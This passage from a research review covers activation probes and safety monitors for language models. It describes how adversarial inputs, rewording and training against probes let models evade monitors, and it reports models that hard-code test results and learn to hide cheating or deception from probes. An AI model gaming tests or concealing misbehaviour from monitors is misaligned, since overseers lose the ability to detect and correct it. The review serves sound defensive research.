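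The attacker needs the answering model's weights, though. Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave the other models images they had optimised against Gemma or LLaVA. The changes had lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on the original model, but they lowered it by at most 0.05 on another model. Applying one fixed change to every image did no more damage than random noise. In older work on image classifiers, by contrast, changes computed on other networks worked well. The attack is therefore a realistic threat to open-weight models, but much less so to a company's private model.

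### Keeping the output probabilities almost the same

A model can give the same answer with different probabilities, such as writing "yes" for two images when the probability of "yes" is 0.95 on one and 0.55 on the other. If the attack worked only by changing these probabilities, a defender could watch them for signs of tampering.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore limited how far the probabilities could move. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for original probabilities pᵢ and new probabilities qᵢ is

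KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is measured in nats and is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The first limit was 0.2 nats at every token of the answer, so no token's probability could change by more than about 0.32. Without a limit, the attack had moved the distribution by up to 2.6 nats.

They then calculated how much of the damage remained. For SAPLMA on InternVL and GQA, in a smaller sample, AUROC was 0.810 without an attack, 0.017 under the unlimited attack and 0.430 under the limited one. The share that remained was

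(0.810 − 0.430) / (0.810 − 0.017) = 0.48

Averaged over the 12 pairings, it was 62% for SAPLMA and 69% for P(IK). SAPLMA stayed below 0.5 in every pairing.

For three of the models, 0.2 nats is still a loose limit, because it is 22 to 68 times the divergence that changing pixels by one brightness level causes. Tightening the limit to 0.05 nats raised SAPLMA's AUROC on these models to between 0.49 and 0.70. Gemma's probabilities normally vary so much with tiny changes to the image that, under the 0.2-nat limit, text sampled from the attacked model differed from normal text no more than two ordinary samples differed from each other. Even so, 83% to 93% of the damage remained on Gemma under that limit.

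This is the closest the image research comes to testing a probe and an uncertainty signal together. In Gemma, an attacker could reverse a probe's ranking while barely changing the probabilities used by an entropy or margin gate. In the other three models, requiring the probabilities to stay very close to normal removed most of the damage. Pairing a probe with a monitor of the output distribution might therefore limit an attacker in some models but not in others. This defense also assumes that the defender can tell what the normal distribution was, but the defender never sees the unaltered image.

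### Why one case held up

Only the coupled readout on Molmo and POPE stayed above 0.5, at 0.520. To explain this result, Khanmohammadi and colleagues split AUROC into two parts.

AUROC is T / N, where N is the number of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and T is how many of them the readout ranks correctly, with a tie counting as ½. In some pairs, the two answers are the same text, for instance when "yes" is right for one picture and wrong for another. In the rest, the answers differ. Splitting the pairs into these two groups gives

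A_adv = (T_same + T_cross) / N = (N_same / N)(T_same / N_same) + (N_cross / N)(T_cross / N_cross)

With w for the share of pairs that have the same answer, N_same / N, this becomes

A_adv = w·A_same + (1 − w)·A_cross

where A_same and A_cross are the AUROCs within each group. The formula is exact for any set of scores, attacked or not, since it only regroups the pairs. For the exception, it gives

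0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.298 + 0.222 = 0.520

The split is useful because the attack damages the two groups differently. When two answers are the same text, the text cannot help the readout rank them. The attacker destroys whatever other information the score contains by moving the two scores past each other, which requires the ranges they can reach to overlap. When the answers differ, each answer's own score also reflects how often that answer is right, and the attacker has to overcome this too. The table compares the exception with two other results for the same readout:

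| Model and benchmark | Pairs with the same answer (w) | Same-answer pairs whose ranges overlap | A_same | A_cross | A_adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, POPE | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.520 |
| InternVL, POPE | 0.498 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Molmo, VQAv2 | 0.051 | 0.384 | 0.514 | 0.236 | 0.250 |

On Molmo, the attack moved this readout too little to make most of the ranges overlap. That was enough to keep AUROC at 0.520 on POPE, where about half the pairs had the same answer. On VQAv2, only 5% of pairs had the same answer, so the pairs with different answers determined the result.

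The exception is of very little use to a defender. The readout's AUROC was only 0.671 before the attack, and its 95% confidence interval after the attack is 0.483 to 0.557, so it may be no better than guessing. The other six readouts on the same model and benchmark all fell to 0.000.

### Gaining robustness by losing information

As the geometry of linear scores would suggest, the attack moved activations mostly in directions that have little to do with the choice of answer. The eight directions most closely tied to that choice contained less than 1% of the movement's squared length, while eight random directions would have contained 0.2% to 0.4%. Adding the attack's typical shift directly to the activations for unaltered images lowered SAPLMA's average score by 0.15 to 0.51. A random shift of the same length had little effect in three of the four models.

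A readout would be provably safe if no allowed change could move any score by more than a small amount γ. An attacker could then lower a correct answer's score and raise a wrong answer's by at most γ each, so any pair more than 2γ apart would keep its order. For SAPLMA on LLaVA and GQA, γ would have to be 0.12 or less to guarantee that the readout did better than guessing from the answer's text alone, but the attack moved its scores by 0.355 on average. In 83 of the 84 cases, at least one score moved too far for such a guarantee. In the remaining case, the readout was already worse than guessing from the text.

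Khanmohammadi and colleagues then tried to train more robust probes. They left the model's weights fixed and penalised a probe whenever its score changed between an image and its altered versions. They decided in advance that a successful probe had to beat a guess based on the answer's text on unaltered images and have an AUROC above 0.55 under attack. No probe met both conditions on any of the 12 pairings. On Gemma and POPE, the lightest penalty gave an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 under attack. The heaviest penalty raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.629. The best result was on LLaVA and POPE, where the AUROC was 0.755 without an attack and 0.536 under attack.

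A two-number activation shows how this trade-off can arise. Suppose the first number is on average 2 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the second is 0.5 higher. Within each group, both numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move the first number by up to 3 and the second by up to 0.1.

| What the probe reads | Gap between averages | AUROC | Gap under attack | AUROC under attack |
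|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 2.0 | 0.92 | 2.0 − 6.0 = −4.0 | 0.002 |
| Second number | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.58 |

The attack both lowers the probe's confidence in correct answers and raises its confidence in wrong ones. Training the probe against the attack makes it more robust but less informative, because its weight shifts from an informative number that is easy to move to a less informative one that is harder to move. Since the language model's weights are fixed, this training cannot create a number that is both informative and hard to move. A probe built directly from the directions that the attack moved least had the same problem.

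These results don't prove that such a probe is impossible. For 11 of the 12 pairings, the researchers saved computing time by training against a weaker attack than the one they tested with. They also didn't retrain the models, and retraining might have changed how far an image can move the informative directions.

Adding random noise to the image and averaging the scores over the noisy copies helped against attacks that ignored the noise, but failed against one that accounted for it. On LLaVA and GQA, the averaged SAPLMA score had an AUROC of 0.808 without an attack, 0.784 on images optimised against the ordinary readout, and 0.200 when the attack took the noise into account. This adaptive test covered only two of the models, but the result matches what Carlini and Wagner found with dropout. Strong JPEG compression reduced the range over which an attacker could move P(IK) by between a quarter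 and two thirds. It also changed 3% to 36% of the models' answers, and nobody tested it against an attacker who expected it.

### Moving the check to a second model

If an attacker can move every readout inside the answering model, a defender could use a separate model to judge the answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a second vision-language model as a verifier and gave it the image, the question and the answer. They tested 12 pairs of models, giving the attacker progressively more access to the verifier. Even with gradient access to the verifier, the attacker had to keep the answering model's output the same.

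| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC, all 12 pairs | Mean AUROC, 9 pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None: images altered against the answering model | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Its accept-or-reject decisions | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Its scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Its gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

In the other three pairs, the researchers could only approximate the verifier's gradients, which weakened the attack. The right-hand column is therefore the better measure of what an attacker with full access can do.

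The verifier kept some of its ability to rank answers when the attacker had no access to it, while the answering model's own readout fell to about 0.05 on the same images. Seeing the verifier's decisions helped the attacker no more, within statistical uncertainty, than using the images already optimised against the answering model. Seeing the verifier's scores helped considerably, and an attacker who could compute its gradients made the verifier as misleading as the internal readouts.

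The verifiers were mediocre even before the attack. Better ones seem harder to attack through queries. In the strongest pair, the judgements the attacker failed to flip started an average of 0.335 from the decision threshold, compared with 0.047 for those that flipped. If the verifier's readout replaces the answering model's, the attacker still has only one score to move.

### Longer answers

Most answers in the main experiments were only a few words long. To test longer ones, the researchers asked three of the models to reason before answering, and their answers typically ran 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo wrote longer answers without being asked. No two of these longer answers were the same, so w was 0 and only A_cross remained. It was also much harder to keep the whole text identical, and only about 3% of the attack's steps did so.

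| Model | P(IK): before → after | SAPLMA: before → after | Token probability: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 | 0.515 → 0.082 |
| LLaVA | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 | 0.552 → 0.351 |
| Molmo | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 | 0.540 → 0.184 |
| Gemma | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 | 0.627 → 0.331 |

The probes lost little on InternVL and LLaVA, but token probability collapsed on both. Having to preserve so much text perhaps limited the changes the attack could use, but under the same requirement it still had room to move token probability. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the models' size, design, natural answer length and sensitivity to small image changes, and none of these explained why the probes held up on only two of the four models.

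This modest result is the study's most encouraging one for probes. The AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.62 under attack are too low for a useful monitor, and a better attack might lower them further. Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt is a reason not to treat one unsuccessful attack as proof of resistance.

### From images to text

Unlike colour values, tokens can't change by small amounts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) shows how this affects attacks on a probe that detects when an AI agent cheats on a task. The researchers first optimised the numbers that represent the input without requiring them to match real tokens. When they replaced the result with the nearest real tokens, the effect on the score disappeared. A search restricted to real tokens worked, producing short sequences that scored as close to 0 or 1 as they wanted. In one sequence, changing one token raised the score from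 0.003 to 0.877.

That change would cause a false alarm rather than an evasion, and the sequences were artificial, with no behaviour to preserve. They still show that restricting inputs to real tokens doesn't make the probe's score stable. In a more realistic test from the same study, Claude Haiku took 30 detected cases of cheating and rewrote the reasoning in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged. The probe missed 7 of the rewritten cases. These count as evasions because the agent's actions were the same, but they required no gradients.

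The second difference is that the readouts on images predicted whether an answer was correct, not whether it was harmful. Correctness probes start with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.85, while the best harm probes exceed 0.99 on familiar data. Those harm probes separate the classes more widely, so an attacker has to move their scores further. But the same answer can be right for one picture and wrong for another, whereas two identical texts are usually either both harmful or both harmless. For a monitor of harmful output, w would therefore be close to 0, as it was with the long answers, where the results were mixed.

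However, an attacker evading a harm probe can let the answer change as long as it stays harmful, and so has many more inputs to choose from.

Experiments on text cover parts of the question. In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), attacks that led language models to give wrong factual answers also raised their uncertainty, enough for classifiers to use it as a hint that an attack had succeeded. Those attacks were designed to cause errors, not to control uncertainty. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues had the same aim as Galil and El-Yaniv, and looked for prompts that would make a model unsure when right and confident when wrong without changing its accuracy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that such prompts make confidence rankings worse. Obadinma and Zhu attacked the confidence that models state in words, but many of their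 edits also changed the answer.

No known experiment on text models has optimised inputs to evade a harm probe, confirmed that the answers stay harmful, and measured the model's uncertainty on those same inputs. Bailey and colleagues evaded harm probes with white-box access, and Yao and colleagues got hijacked answers past confidence gates, but the two studies used different models, inputs and tasks. It remains unknown whether one text can do both, and how much harder such a text is to find than one that does only one.

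## Can probes and models be trained to resist evasion?

A developer can try to make evasion harder by improving the probe or by retraining the language model so that harmful behaviour stays detectable in its activations. Improving the probe takes fewer resources and doesn't change the model's answers, but in the image experiments by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, probes trained against attacks became more robust only by becoming less informative. Retraining the model could give the probe better information to work from, but it could also train the model to evade the probe.

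### Reading every layer

Training on more varied examples helps probes cope with ordinary variation, as Kumar found by adding writing styles. Reading many tokens reduces the damage from typing errors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues also had their linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4 read all layers. It joins each token's activations from those layers into one long vector and computes a single weighted sum.

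Researchers tested a probe that reads all of a model's layers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got a harmful answer past the probe. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a classifier built on a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

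Part of this performance came from the training method. Each exchange has one label, but the probe has to produce a score at every token so that it can stop an answer partway through. A harmful exchange often begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score there too. The researchers therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z̄_t at token t, and multiply the loss at that token by

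weight_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

where the sum runs over all scored tokens s. If three positions have smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the position closest to a false alarm. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the combination worked best.

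An attacker now has to keep the smoothed score low throughout the answer. But reading more layers doesn't guarantee protection against gradient-based attacks, because it also gives the attacker more weights to exploit. The 7,000 exchanges don't show whether the probe resists deliberate evasion, because nobody had adjusted them to evade it.

People attacked the finished system, in which the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness. This is good evidence of how well the probe and classifier together resist attackers who can only submit queries, but it doesn't show how well the probe would resist them alone.

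### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

An attacker can disguise a request, or get the model to disguise its answer, so that the disguised text looks harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced separate text classifiers for prompts and answers with a single classifier that reads the answer in the context of the prompt. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. The difference could be chance, since at the old rate 226,000 queries would have turned up only about four. The new system also used a larger model to check answers.

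A probe can likewise read activations while the model writes. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe for the first few tokens of the answer, aimed at attacks that supply the opening words of a compliant reply. In November 2026, Mitra added a note explaining that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported, so the figures that follow are not evidence of how well such probes work. The paper reported that none of 40 such attacks succeeded on any of seven models. It reported weaker results against inputs chosen to minimise the probe's score, with 65% caught on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Mistral-7B.

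According to the note, the paper's theoretical argument still stands. It concerns defences that intervene only when an activation looks unlike a benign reference, such as the range of activations that harmless prompts produce. If an attacker finds an input whose activation falls inside that range, the defence does nothing, however often it checks. This is nearly true by definition. It also applies to a probe that reads the answer, because any input that keeps every score below the threshold gets through. Reading the answer still helps, because the attacker has to keep the score low while the model is writing the harmful content.

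### The objection to training a model on its monitor

If the model's weights can change, a developer could train the model by penalising it whenever the probe's score is high. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique" in March 2025, arguing that "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". The score can fall because the model has stopped misbehaving, or because it still misbehaves but with activations that the probe doesn't detect. Training rewards both equally, and if the model learns to hide its misbehaviour, the developer can no longer rely on the probe to reveal it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a similar argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022, then defends some exceptions.

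Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). Nanda doesn't know whether the technique would do more good than harm in the most advanced models, but thinks it would be "a clear mistake" not to do the research to find out.

### Frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a probe can keep up with a model that trains against it. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral-7B, whose developers had not trained it to refuse, and a version of Llama-3-8B from which they had removed the ability to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B. In the harmfulness runs, each of the 50 training steps had four parts:

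1. The model writes answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores the activations at every token of those answers, at layer 19.
3. The training procedure computes gradients through the probe and adjusts a small set of added weights in the model to lower the scores.
4. The probe trains again on its original 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts, using the activations that the changed model computes for them.

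Leaving out the last part gives a frozen probe. The loss for the model is

L = L_probe + β·L_KL

L_probe = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harm. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum behind the average, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. L_KL is there to preserve the model's other abilities. It is the KL divergence between the original and retrained models' predictions on ordinary instructions, and β, which was 4 or 16, sets its weight. Some runs used 16 non-linear probes that together flag a token if any one of them does. Their losses are added together.

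With frozen probes, L_probe fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, as judged by a language model. Continuously updating the probes reduced harmfulness substantially. The frozen probes failed because training had shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless answers in the direction that lowers the probe's score. Suppose harmful answers score 1.5 on average and harmless ones −1.5, with a threshold of 0. If both averages fall by 2.5, to −1.0 and −4.0, the probe flags almost nothing, even though the averages are still 3 apart. An updated probe adjusts to the shift, so the model can't evade it for long by shifting all the activations together. The updated probes' weight vectors rotated by up to about 90° during training.

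The models had therefore hidden from one particular probe, and harmful text was still recognisable to others. The researchers trained a new linear probe on each finished model and measured its AUROC on held-out texts:

| Model | Before training | After training with a frozen probe | After training with an updated probe | After training with a new probe at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
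| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For honesty, new probes on the models trained with updated probes scored 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

This is strong evidence against the claim that such training always makes models unreadable, but the test was easier than real monitoring. The new probes classified texts from a public dataset, so they might still miss harmful answers that the retrained model writes itself. They may also have relied partly on vocabulary. When the retrained Llama was asked about making a bomb and replied with a dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

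### What this training does for robustness

The researchers attacked the retrained models by adding optimised suffixes to prompts and by supplying the start of a compliant answer. Harmfulness stayed low under both attacks in the models trained with 16 updated probes. The researchers also applied a method that edits a model's weights to stop it refusing. This raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama-3-8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but the harmfulness of the models trained with updated probes changed by only −0.03 to +0.07.

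The researchers acknowledge that they used these attacks only to make the model comply, without trying to evade the probe. The results show that the retrained models had become less willing or less able to give harmful answers, but not that a probe attached to them would be harder to evade.

The models lost little ordinary ability, partly because the researchers only considered versions that kept at least 95% of the original performance on three benchmarks. With a single updated probe, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 0.56 to 0.53 for Mistral and rose from 0.61 to 0.62 for Llama. The quality of answers to harmful requests fell more. At most 1% were explicit refusals. Many changed the subject to something harmless or contained no usable instructions, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. The probe penalises harmful answers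 but contains no information about what a good refusal looks like.

Training for honesty gave cleaner results. On 100 questions from MASK, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged the false premise in the question.

### When models learn to hide

Frozen probes don't always fail. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used them to choose between answers. Google's Gemma-3-1B wrote five answers to each prompt, a probe picked the most and least toxic, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the training with a text classifier making the choice:

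| What chose the answers | Toxic answers after training (23% before) | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training that never used a probe did the most damage to later probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing by probe score favors keeping the features that the probe reads. They ran each version only once, on a small model, and describe the results as noisy, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

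*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a probe can stop working even if it is kept out of training. It studies coding tasks in which a model can cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. The literature review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on these tasks, with no probe involved, cut the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating still detected it with an AUROC of 1.00.

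When Taufeeque and colleagues penalised high probe scores, some models stayed honest and others learned to evade the probe. They used standard reinforcement learning, which is less direct than computing gradients through the probe. It makes answers with high probe scores less likely, but does not directly train the model to write the same answer with different activations. Many of the evasive models changed their text instead, for instance by presenting the cheat as sound engineering. Stronger penalties on the probe's score and on drifting away from the original model made honest results more likely.

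Retraining the probes during the model's training made little difference in those experiments, according to the review. Updating a probe seems to matter most when training computes gradients through it, because the model can then lower the score by shifting its activations. If the model instead learns to write deceptive text that the probe scores as honest, a refitted probe may make the same mistake. Cundy and Gleave, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), found that their lie detector relied partly on spurious correlations, which makes such a mistake possible.

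Another way to deal with shifting activations is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the retrained model's answers. Changes in the retrained model's activations then can't affect the score. The review describes a project by Prasad and colleagues that used this method to reduce invented facts. The resulting model, used together with the probes, was 58% less likely to invent facts than the original, and the probes still worked on it afterwards.

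Refitting is most seriously limited when a model has learned to conceal particular activations. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that refitting monitors on such a model's ordinary activations raised recall only from 0.040 to 0.146, while fitting them on known examples of concealment raised it to 0.986. A defender would first need another way to find those examples.

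### Activation Consistency Training

Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains the model, without using a probe, to produce the same internal state for a disguised request as for the plain version. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied it to five models that reason before they answer.

The training data consist of pairs, each with a clean prompt and a wrapped version that an attacker might write. For harmful requests, the wrapped prompt is a rewording that got the original model to comply. The two prompts usually share no text from the user, but both end with the same formatting tokens, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. ACT compares the activations at those tokens:

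L_ACT = average over pairs of Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_wrapped[ℓ, t] − h_clean[ℓ, t]‖²

where ℓ runs over all layers and t over the shared tokens. The model in training computes h_wrapped, while h_clean comes from the original model and stays fixed. A similar term for harmless prompts discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Bringing the activations closer together also limits how differently a linear probe that reads one of those tokens can score the two prompts. In the earlier worked example, where ‖w‖₂ was 1.28, activations within 0.5 of each other would have scores within 0.64, so a probe that flagged the plain request by more than 0.64 would also flag the disguised one. This limit applies even to probes trained before ACT, because the targets come from the original model. But it helps only when the distance is small, and an attacker would look for inputs where it isn't. Shah and colleagues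 measured the models' answers but not how well probes worked afterwards.

To test the answers, they trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, using reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, it had up to 40 attempts at each one. They compared ACT with output training, which teaches the model to give the wrapped prompt the same written reasoning and answer as the clean one. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, and the effect of ACT on MMLU:

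| Model | No defence | Output training | ACT | MMLU before → after ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

ACT needed only about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless prompts, to achieve this. However, it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, which is substantial and more than the 0.4 to 2.4 points lost with output training.

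ACT did much worse against instructions planted in a document. On Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded at least once in eight tries on 59% of examples. On the other models, that share ranged from 37% for GPT-OSS-20B to nearly 100% for Gemma-4-E4B. An attacker is more likely to succeed with eight tries than with one, but a developer who had run only the fixed attacks would still have badly overestimated the defence.

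ACT models seem to commit to refusing harmful requests before they start to reason. The researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended versions that ended in a decision to comply. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output training complied.

Much of this effect lies along a single direction in activation space, which Shah and colleagues computed as the average difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens. In Qwen3-8B, adding that direction to the original model's activations made it refuse almost all the disguised harmful requests, and subtracting it from the ACT model's activations made that model comply with most of them. These changes had a similarly clear effect in Qwen3-1.7B but only a partial one in the other three models.

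A defence that depends so heavily on one direction could be vulnerable to an attacker who can compute gradients, and Shah and colleagues say they didn't test such attacks. But they edited the activations directly in their experiment, so it's still unknown whether any prompt could produce the same shift.

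## How should a monitor be set up and tested?

No known training method makes a probe safe to rely on alone, so developers use probes as one layer of a larger system. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run systems in which a probe scores traffic and passes flagged cases to a language-model classifier, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Such a system can fail even if both classifiers are good, because its developer may set it up to pass the wrong cases to the second one.

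### One request through a cascade

Suppose a user asks an AI model how attackers broke into a well-known company in 2017. The question is harmless, but it resembles a request for help with an attack. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, called a cascade, the probe first computes a score s from the model's activations. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, then determine what happens:

- If s ≤ τ₁, the system treats the request as harmless.
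- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, a language model reads the request and decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the system raises an alarm.

With τ₁ = 0.5 and τ₂ = 2.0, a score of 1.4 would send the question to the language model, which should recognise it as a question about history. A request that scored 3.1 would raise an alarm immediately. The alarm might block the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer, depending on the developer's setup.

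The cascade costs less because the probe classifies most requests without the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If every request cost the same to classify, only one in 50 would go to Flash. The error estimates overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

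The error here is a weighted average that counts one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic as much as ten points of missed attacks. This weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but a probe with a low error can still miss many attacks. The probe the researchers selected had a weighted error of 2.64% but missed 42% of the attacks in one test set.

### Prompts of a million tokens

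Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a request in a very long text. Kramár and colleagues tested this by placing harmful requests before, between or after the contents of public code repositories. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
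|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maximums | 0.0% | 82.1% |

In a million-token prompt, averaging the probe's scores over all tokens almost completely hides a harmful request. Using the highest single-token scores detects the request, but any of the million tokens in a harmless prompt could also score high and cause a false alarm. Averaging scores within short windows makes the selected probe less sensitive to a single unusual token.

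### Requests that never reach the second classifier

Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as part of a story, and used an automated grader to check that the response was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42% of these, compared with 9% of short attacks in plain wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Another probe missed only 4%, but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The researchers call this adaptive red teaming, but the rewriting model made only one attempt at each request and used no gradients, so the test was much milder than an attack optimised against the probe.

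The language model can correct a miss by the probe only if the input scores above τ₁. The cascade therefore relies on the probe giving middling scores to the cases it is likely to get wrong. That works fairly well on ordinary traffic, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the probe is confidently wrong. In the earlier worked example, lowering a request's score from 3.1 to 2.0 took a shift of 0.86 in the most effective direction. Lowering it to 0.5 would take a shift of about 2.0, which is harder, but the language model would then never read the request.

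A developer can close part of this gap by also sending a random sample of low-scoring requests to the language model. Sampling 1% would add about 1% of the cost of classifying everything, or roughly half of what the cascade already costs. If the language model correctly flags 80% of the evading requests it receives, the system has a 0.8% chance of catching each one, but an 80% chance of catching at least one of 200. Sampling can therefore find persistent attackers, but it does little to stop their first success.

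### Monitoring an agent while it works

An agent's session can mix harmless and harmful steps, so a monitor also has to find the harmful ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores every token as an agent works. They split sessions into chunks of one request, action or explanation each, and had a language model label about a million chunks for training. The probe has about 350,000 weights and carries a small memory from token to token, so earlier messages can affect the score.

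The researchers tested the probe on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. With the limit at 1%, the probe caught 65.0%. The test left out chunks that the labelling model couldn't classify consistently, so real traffic may be harder. On isolated requests, language-model classifiers did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

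Monitoring reduced output by just 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and the probe on its own graphics processor, even though users received each token only after the probe had scored it. But the alarm didn't always come in time. Of 2,828 harmful sessions, the alarm first sounded before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865, sounded later in 795, and never sounded in 168.

Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks on Beam from an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. The probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours. The attacker had worked against Beam without the probe and received no feedback from the probe, so the researchers describe this as a test of whether the probe intercepts recorded attacks, not whether it resists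 attackers who adapt to it. They also leave open whether the probe would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade monitoring.

The false positive rate varied widely with the source of the traffic. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, 6.9% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, although the Gray Swan figure is very uncertain.

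### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies a standard statistical method that limits the false positive rate with a stated level of confidence. The method requires only harmless examples, but they must be independent and come from the same distribution as future harmless traffic.

The developer scores m harmless examples and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score, where r is still to be chosen. Only a score above the threshold raises an alarm, so r − 1 of the examples would raise one, assuming no ties.

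Suppose the developer has 100 examples and wants to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. Consider the 5% of all harmless traffic that scores highest. The threshold is too low if fewer than r of the 100 examples come from that group. Each example has a 5% chance of coming from it, so for r = 2 the probability of a threshold that is too low is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.006 + 0.031 = 0.037

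The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Threshold | Calibration examples above it | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 0.6% |
| Second highest | 1 | 3.7% |
| Third highest | 2 | 11.8% |
| Sixth highest | 5 | 61.6% |

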